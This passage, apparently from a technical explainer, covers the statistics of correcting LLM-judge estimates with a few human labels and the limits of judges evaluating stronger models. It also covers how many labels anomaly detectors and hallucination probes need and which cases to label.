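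### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

A small random sample of true labels from the new data can distinguish between the two hospitals. The remaining question is how much a large number of machine judgements can add to it. Let s be 1 if a model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let s̃ be the judge's verdict on the same answer. The model's accuracy is the average of s, which has two parts:

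E[s] = E[s̃] + E[s − s̃]

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) estimates a model's accuracy by adding two parts. The first is the accuracy according to the judge, estimated from N answers that only the judge has graded. The second is a correction for the judge's average mistake, estimated from n answers that also have true labels. If the judge is too lenient, the first part is too high, but the correction offsets the excess on average, so the total has no systematic error.

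When N is much larger than n, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second part, whose variance is Var(s − s̃)/n. A poor judge can make this larger than Var(s)/n, the variance from using the true labels alone. The judge has to be more accurate when the evaluated model is better. If half of all outcomes are positive, the judge must be wrong less than 25% of the time to help. If only 10% are, the limit is about 9.5%.

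Later versions avoid most of this risk by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = mean_n(s) + λ × [mean_N(s̃) − mean_n(s̃)]

Here mean_n is an average over the n labelled answers and mean_N an average over the other N. The bracket compares the judge's verdicts on the two samples. Its average value is zero, so any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased. The variance is

[Var(s) − 2λ Cov(s, s̃)]/n + λ² Var(s̃) (1/n + 1/N)

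which is smallest at λ = Cov(s, s̃) / [(1 + n/N) Var(s̃)]. Substituting this value gives

[Var(s)/n] × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With a very large N, the judge therefore reduces the variance by a share ρ², and n true labels are worth n/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the model's actual correctness, is about 0.58, and ρ² is about 0.34. With 200 true labels and 20,000 further judgements, the variance falls by a third, which makes the estimate as precise as one from 300 labels alone. The 95% margin of error shrinks from 5.5 points to 4.5, and millions of extra judgements would reduce it by almost nothing more.

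In one such evaluation, people might mark 158 of the 200 answers as right, or 79%. If the judge accepts 75% of those 200 but 78% of the other 20,000, the labelled answers were probably a little worse than average. The best λ is about 0.55, so the estimate rises by 0.55 times the 3-point gap, from 79% to about 80.7%.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the approach by estimating the difference in quality between pairs of systems in six machine-translation datasets. The 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model, were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA's scores with human ones brought that rate close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

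The formula is slightly too optimistic for small samples because developers have to estimate λ from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, this makes the weighted estimate worse than the labels alone if the judge is uninformative. Even with an informative judge, the method helps only above a minimum number of labels. Gao and colleagues also found that the usual significance test could report too many false differences with few labels, and they recommend a permutation test instead.

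### When the judge is no better than the model

The most important evaluations are often of new models that may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in this case a judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The true score and the judge's score are both binary.
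- The n answers with both scores and the N answers with only the judge's score are independent random samples from the same distribution.
- The estimate is unbiased whatever the judge's error rates are, and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the true score at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right.

Dorner and colleagues show that, under the first three assumptions, no method has a lower variance than the weighted estimate above with the best λ. Adding the fourth assumption limits ρ² to at most 0.5, so the estimate with n labels is at most as precise as one from 2n labels alone.

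The limit arises because, when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, at most half of its rejections are correct. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the judge agrees with the truth at most 90% of the time, so the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. If it catches all 100 of the model's errors, it must also reject at least 100 right answers. If it misses 40 errors, it catches 60 and must reject at least 60 right answers. The best such judge catches all 100 errors and rejects exactly 100 right answers, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and makes each label worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the best such judge makes each label worth 1.98.

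High agreement can therefore be almost worthless. In this example, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with the truth 90% of the time but provide no information. The lower limit is 50% because a judge that is usually wrong could be very informative if the developer reversed its verdicts.

The limit is tighter when the judge shares the new classifier's mistakes. Suppose a task has two classes and the new classifier is right whenever the judge is. The judge then makes every error the new classifier makes, so it accepts all of them. Dorner and colleagues show that each label is then worth at most 1.125 labels used without the judge. If a developer used such a judge alone to rank several better classifiers, the ranking would be exactly backwards. Kim and colleagues saw a milder version with real language models, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated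 more accurate ones.

### How far the limit extends

In the 2024 experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the gain often stayed below two even when the fourth assumption did not hold. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot replies, GPT-4's judgements never doubled the value of the labels.

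Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate, but not when judging the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues extended their limit to such scores for the weighted estimate, though not for every unbiased method. They also showed that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with a quarter as many mistakes could make each label worth up to eight. This higher limit matters for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

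In later work, Gao and colleagues used non-binary scores and again saved about ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between human and automatic score differences. Halving the number of labels would therefore require a correlation of about 0.71. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) drops the assumption that samples are independent, which fails when, for example, many answers concern the same document. The factor 1 − ρ² remains, but ρ then also depends on how the true labels are spread across the groups.

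A larger saving is possible if the developer already knows something about the judge's errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false acceptance into the estimate. If both rates were known exactly, no new labels would be necessary. In the earlier example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 78% overall, so the model's accuracy must be

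(0.78 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 80%

But this calculation requires estimates of those rates, which may differ for the next model. Suppose a new model is also right 80% of the time, but its errors are more convincing and the judge accepts 50% of them. The judge would then accept 82% of all answers, and the same calculation with the old rates would give an accuracy of 87%.

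## How many human labels remain, and what does a small number buy?

A few hundred true labels can correct a judge's estimate of an error rate. Many detectors described as label-free depend on labels too, often because a developer used labels to choose settings or train the underlying network. Any comparison of methods should count these labels, since a developer with few labels could use them in other ways.

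### Labels inside methods called label-free

HaloScope uses 100 labelled validation answers to choose its settings, a sizeable number compared with its unlabelled data. On TruthfulQA, Du and colleagues set aside a quarter of the questions for testing and 100 for validation, which left about 513 as unlabelled data, or roughly one label for every five unlabelled answers. The main comparison doesn't include a probe trained directly on the 100 labelled answers, so it doesn't show whether HaloScope makes better use of them than such a probe would.

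Du and colleagues say the method requires no human annotation. However, the program that graded the 100 answers relied on reference answers written by people. A developer without reference answers would probably have to grade 100 answers by hand.

A validation set of 100 answers supports only coarse choices. If half the answers are false, a measured AUROC of about 79% has a standard error of roughly 4.5 percentage points. Some choices change AUROC by about that much. For example, with the language model OPT-6.7B, reading the activations at a different point within each layer raised HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 69.0% to 73.2%. Du and colleagues used the better location for OPT models and a different one for LLaMA models. The figures in this comparison match the main results exactly, so the test answers may have influenced the choice.

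Other methods from earlier sections contain labels of different kinds.

| Method | Labels it still used |
|---|---|
| HaloScope | 100 graded answers, to choose settings |
| Contrast-consistent search | Labelled test data, to decide which end of its direction means "true" |
| Internal Coherence Maximization on TruthfulQA | Correct labels, inside its consistency rule |
| SAL | 25,000 class labels on inliers |
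| WOODS | Class labels on inliers, and some labelled outliers for validation |
| Medix | Labelled outliers, to choose settings |

These labels differ greatly in how much work they take. A company that has built an image classifier already has the class labels and can reuse them. Labelled outliers for validation are much harder to get, because someone has to find the outliers first. Even a detector that learns only from inliers needs someone to confirm that its training data are normal.

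### When do class labels on inliers help?

*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares features learned with and without class labels. Its theory treats every image, including altered copies, as a point in a network. The link between two points is stronger if they are more likely to be copies of the same original. Class labels add links between images of the same class. Contrastive training then finds features that reproduce the main patterns in these links.

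Suppose the known classes are two breeds of cat, Ragdoll and Sphynx, and the outlier is a third breed, the Scottish Fold. Without class labels, the features of all three breeds may overlap. Training with labels groups each known breed's features more tightly, which can leave the Scottish Fold outside both groups. A dog is only weakly linked to the cats, so its features may be separate even without labels. The theory therefore predicts that class labels help most with outliers that resemble the inliers.

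The theorem is weaker than this prediction suggests. It compares two upper limits on a detector's error, one with class labels and one without. A smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller error, although Du and colleagues argue that the two behave similarly.

The main experiment used a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, with and without its class labels. A linear probe was then fitted to separate inliers from outliers. In one test, the probe was trained on three quarters of an outlier collection and tested on the remaining quarter. In the other, it was trained on 300,000 random web images and tested on a different collection. The table shows FPR95.

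| Test outliers | Same collection, no class labels | Same collection, class labels | Web images, no class labels | Web images, class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.1% | 0.1% | 75.6% | 68.7% |
| Textures | 0.4% | 0.2% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Places365 scenes | 0.7% | 0.4% | 75.4% | 66.6% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.2% | 0.2% | 83.6% | 74.1% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 1.7% | 1.0% | 63.4% | 51.4% |
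| CIFAR-10 photographs | 62.2% | 58.3% | 94.5% | 91.1% |

CIFAR-10 is the collection most like the inliers. When the probe had learned from the same collection, class labels helped most on CIFAR-10, as the theory predicts. When it had learned from web images, whether they helped most on CIFAR-10 depended on the measure. Class labels raised AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by an average of 6.1 points on the other five collections. But they lowered FPR95 by only 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 7.4 on the others. The CIFAR-10 figure is also uncertain, since the result with class labels varied by about 3.3 points between three runs.

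Class labels therefore usually improve the features, by an amount that is hard to predict. Du and colleagues added class labels to a self-supervised task. Their result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a network trained on class labels alone could barely tell dogs from cats, because that network had learned only to separate its known classes.

Both versions also needed known outliers to fit the probe, so the experiment measures how much information the features contain. A detector without outlier labels might not be able to use all of that information.

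### Choosing a detector without labels

A developer with no labelled outliers still has to choose a detector. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. Most of the datasets were tables of numbers, such as medical records or payments. None of the 14 unsupervised algorithms was statistically better than all the others.

The choice of detector still matters a lot on any one dataset. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the data are around an example with how crowded they are around its neighbours. COPOD scores an example by how far its values lie in the tails of the data. On ALOI, a set of image measurements, LOF ranked first with an AUROC of 66.6% and COPOD ranked tenth with 53.8%. On a set of breast-cancer records, COPOD ranked first with 99.7%, while LOF scored 40.6%, worse than random guessing.

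Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested whether a program could choose a detector and its settings without labels. They ran eight detectors with various settings, 297 candidates in all, on 39 tasks. They then tested seven strategies for selecting good candidates using only the input data and the candidates' scores.

None of the seven selection methods was practically useful. The candidates they chose performed only about as well as a state-of-the-art detector with random settings, so a developer could have skipped the selection and used such a detector instead.

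Some of the difficulty of choosing a detector without labels is inherent. Preferring the candidate whose scores agree best with the rest, for example, would favour any mistake that most candidates shared. The data also don't show which unusual cases matter. A hospital looking for diseased patients and an engineer looking for faulty scanners could start from the same images and need different detectors.

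Past benchmark results can be used to get around this problem. Han and colleagues suggest using their results, which required labels to produce, to train a program that recommends detectors for new datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did something similar for image classifiers.

A few labelled outliers also help in choosing a detector. With 20 labelled outliers, plentiful inliers and an AUROC near 80%, the standard error of the AUROC is about 6 points. That is easily precise enough to reject LOF on the breast-cancer records, where it trails COPOD by 59 points, but not to tell a detector at 80% from one at 77%. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 320 labelled outliers.

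### What does 1% of the anomalies buy?

Labels can also train the detector. ADBench includes seven algorithms it calls semi-supervised, most of which learn from a few labelled anomalies and many unlabelled rows. It also includes nine ordinary supervised classifiers. Most of the semi-supervised algorithms beat the best unsupervised one with 1% of the training anomalies labelled, while most of the supervised classifiers needed 10% to do so.

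With 1% of anomalies labelled, the median AUROC was 75.6% for the semi-supervised algorithms and 60.8% for the supervised ones. With 5% labelled, the medians were 81.0% and 72.7%. The semi-supervised algorithms did better because they also learned from the unlabelled rows. When most anomalies were labelled, the two groups performed about equally well.

This percentage amounts to a small number of labels. Han and colleagues limited large datasets to 10,000 rows, expanded small ones to 1,000 by resampling, and trained on 70% of the rows. These rules give the approximate numbers below.

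| Dataset | Anomalies in the training data | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 12 | 0.1 |
| Thyroid disease | 65 | 0.7 |
| Mammography | 162 | 1.6 |
| Spam | 1,175 | 12 |
| Gamma-ray telescope | 2,461 | 25 |

Across the 47 datasets that were originally tables, 1% of the anomalies is a median of about 1.6 labelled examples. In 18 of them, 1% is less than one anomaly, so the experiment must have used one label or none. The headline result therefore describes what happens with only a few labelled anomalies.

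Finding a handful of outliers to label takes more work than labelling them. In the card-fraud data, where 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, a person has to check about 580 random payments, on average, to find one fraud. Labelling a fixed percentage of outliers also takes more labels in larger systems, since 1% of 17,000 frauds is 170 labels.

Results on the smallest datasets may overstate how much labels help. Twelve of the 47 datasets began with fewer than 1,000 rows. One had 148 rows and six anomalies, so expanding it to 1,000 rows produced about 40 anomalies, mostly copies. If Han and colleagues made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, some test anomalies were identical to labelled ones.

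The comparison also dates from 2022, and unsupervised detectors such as OUTFORMER have improved since, so a few labels may now add less than they did. Yao and colleagues still found a few labels useful in their 2026 comparison.

Labels also help when an anomaly repeats. Many copies of one fraudulent payment form a dense group, which an unsupervised detector may treat as normal. When Han and colleagues copied anomalies until there were six times as many, median AUROC fell by 16.4% for unsupervised algorithms and hardly changed for semi-supervised and supervised ones. Occasional labelling mistakes did little harm. With 5% of labels wrong, median AUROC fell by 1.5% for semi-supervised algorithms and 1.9% for supervised ones. However, both tests started with every anomaly labelled, and one wrong label matters far more when there are only two labels.

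### Knowing the type of anomaly can be worth more than labels

Han and colleagues also fitted models to the normal rows of real datasets and used them to generate four types of anomaly.

| Type | How the anomalies differ from normal rows | Best unsupervised algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Local | They spread more widely around the same centres | LOF |
| Global | They fall anywhere in a box slightly larger than the data | Nearest-neighbour distance |
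| Dependency | Each column looks normal, but the usual relationships between columns are missing | Nearest-neighbour distance |
| Clustered | They form groups of their own, away from the normal rows | One-class support vector machine |

For the first three types, the best unsupervised algorithm beat most of the algorithms that used labels. On local anomalies, LOF beat all of those algorithms except XGBOD, even when every training anomaly had a label. XGBOD overtook LOF only when more than half the anomalies had labels.

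Local anomalies surround the normal data, so a few labelled examples are little help in predicting where the next will appear. LOF uses a general rule that covers them all. Clustered anomalies resemble each other, so a few labelled examples are enough to characterise the whole group, and the algorithms that used labels did better on them.

In practice, a developer rarely knows the type of anomaly so precisely. Han and colleagues generated these anomalies from simple formulas and used the correct labels to identify the best unsupervised algorithm for each type. The result is most useful to someone who understands the process well, such as an engineer who knows that a failing pump breaks the usual relationship between pressure and flow.

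XGBOD adds the scores of several unsupervised detectors to a classifier's input as extra columns. The classifier then uses labels to learn how much weight to give each detector's general rule, as well as to recognise particular anomalies.

### How many labels does a hallucination detector need?

Two papers from 2026 measured how much probes improve with more labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained probes on 25 to 500 labelled answers and on the full training set, repeating each test with ten random samples. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, the two main probes, SAPLMA and DRIFT, came close to their best performance with 250 labels.

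The paper describes 250 labels as roughly 15% of the training set, but they are 15% of all 1,634 answers and about 19% of those available for training. More importantly, the best AUROCs were modest, at 75% and 73%. Asking the model whether its answer was true reached 68% without any labels, so the 250 labels added 5 to 7 points.

The number of labels needed varied widely between datasets. On HaluBench, the best probe improved little beyond 20 labels and reached 91%, compared with about 68% for the best detector without labels. Some of that gain may come from HaluBench's wording problem. On RAGTruth, the results remained unstable even with 400 labels. A developer can't assume that 250 labels will be enough for a new task.

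The other paper, *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), concerns models that answer questions about pictures. These models contain many *attention heads*, small units that determine which parts of the input influence each new word. The detector records how each head divides its attention among the image, the question, the system's instructions and the text written so far. It then measures how far this division departs from the head's usual behaviour on correct words, and combines these differences using a linear probe.

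Wang and colleagues varied the number of labels for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model. They tested it on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Each label records whether a "yes" or "no" is correct.

| Labelled answers of each kind | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 93.6% |
| 100 | 94.3% |
| 200 | 94.4% |
| 500 | 95.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.2% |
| 2,000 | 96.8% |
| About 2,400 (all) | 96.9% |

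The later labels are still useful, although the curve looks almost flat. The detector puts a wrong answer and a right one in the wrong order 6.4% of the time with 50 labels of each kind, and 3.1% of the time with the full set, which has about 48 times as many labels.

The first labels improve detection surprisingly little on this task. A label-free score that uses only the probability the model gives to the answer has an AUROC of 93.3%. The detector with 100 labels in total beats it by 0.3 points.

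Labels matter far more when the model writes freely. On M-HalDetect, where experts marked false passages in picture descriptions, the probability score reached 50.9% and the fully trained detector 85.2%. On another set of descriptions, the figures were 48.6% and 92.9%. But the published curve of results by number of labels covers only the yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't show how many labels the harder tasks need.

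POPE labels also take unusually little work to produce. People had already listed the objects in each picture, so a program could determine which answer was correct. Wang and colleagues also supplied both "yes" and "no" for every question instead of collecting the model's own mistakes. An annotator checking a long description has to read and compare much more for each label.

### Which cases should people label?

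*Active selection* uses a detector's current scores to choose which cases a person labels next. Labelling the highest-scoring cases finds more outliers than labelling random ones. In the first section's example with 1% outliers, labelling 100 flagged inputs would find about 14 outliers, compared with one in 100 random inputs.

Labelling cases near the threshold helps to decide where to set it. Suppose a detector ranks 1,000 cases perfectly, with every outlier above every inlier, but nobody knows where the outliers begin. A person labels the middle case. If it's an inlier, the outliers begin somewhere above it. Otherwise, they begin at that case or below it. Labelling the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten labels are enough to find the boundary. Labelling ten randomly chosen cases would typically leave a range of about 180 cases. Real rankings contain mistakes, so a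 developer would need several labels around each point they check.

In an experiment by Bashari and colleagues with contaminated reference data, checking the 50 highest-scoring reference cases raised detections to 1.79 times those of the standard method, while using 50 labels to build a random reference set led to no detections. The targeted labels worked because they covered the cases that distorted the threshold, and the other reference cases remained in use.

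Many organisations get human labels as a by-product, because people already review the cases a detector flags. For instance, a fraud team marks each suspicious payment as genuine or fraudulent, and the developer can retrain the detector on those decisions.

Nobody reviews the cases that the detector accepts, so this feedback leaves out the outliers it misses, which are the ones that could improve it most. In the first section's example, the detector missed 20 outliers among 9,425 accepted inputs, so finding one would take about 470 labels on randomly chosen accepted inputs.

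Labels from deliberately selected cases are also unsuitable for measuring an error rate directly. If 14% of the flagged inputs are outliers, the share among all inputs may be very different. To estimate that share, a developer can reserve some labels for a random sample, or record each case's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

### Do labels teach only the known kinds of outlier?

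A detector trained on labelled outliers learns what past outliers looked like, but future ones may differ. ADBench can't measure this risk in its real datasets, because it splits them at random, which puts the same kinds of anomaly in the training and test data. Its results with 1% of anomalies labelled therefore show how well a detector learns known kinds from few labels.

In the experiment on class labels, a probe trained on house numbers missed 0.1% of new house numbers, while a probe trained on 300,000 web images missed 68.7% of them. KNN+, which learns from inliers alone, missed 32.2% of house numbers in the SAL experiments. The networks and training methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training on even a very large set of labelled outliers can be worse than using none if they differ too much from the outliers the detector later meets.

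A probe trained on labelled hallucinations from one dataset can also perform poorly on another. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their DRIFT probe on HaluBench, it had an AUROC of 80.4% after training on HaluBench itself, but 58.6% after training on TruthfulQA. After training on medical, legal or retrieved-document questions, it scored between 30.7% and 34.6%, so it usually ranked true answers as more suspicious than false ones. The 80.4% is below the 91.5% in the paper's main results, which suggests that the transfer test used a different set-up.

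Whether labels are worth the risk depends on how often new kinds of outlier appear. In the retinal benchmark, the fully labelled detector caught 95.0% of a disease it had learned and 32.7% of one it hadn't. Suppose a detector without labels catches 70% of both at the same false-alarm rate. If w is the share of cases that are of a new kind, the labelled detector catches

95.0% − 62.3% × w

This exceeds 70% when w is below about 40%. Labels are therefore worth collecting if most outliers are familiar and all misses are equally serious. If missing a new disease is much more dangerous than missing a known one, the detector without labels can be the better choice even when new diseases are rare.

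A developer can reduce the risk of overfitting to particular outliers by using the labels for simpler choices. In Lee and Kang's tests, choosing a single constant on labelled outliers didn't inflate the results, but fitting a whole detector to them did. With 20 labelled outliers, choosing between a few existing detectors is therefore safer than training a new one.

Another option is to run two detectors, one that uses labelled outliers and one that doesn't, and flag any input that either one flags. If each has a false alarm rate of at most 2.5% on inliers, the combined rate is at most 5%. Each detector misses more outliers than it would with the full 5% allowance, but the one without labels can flag new kinds of outlier that don't resemble the labelled ones.
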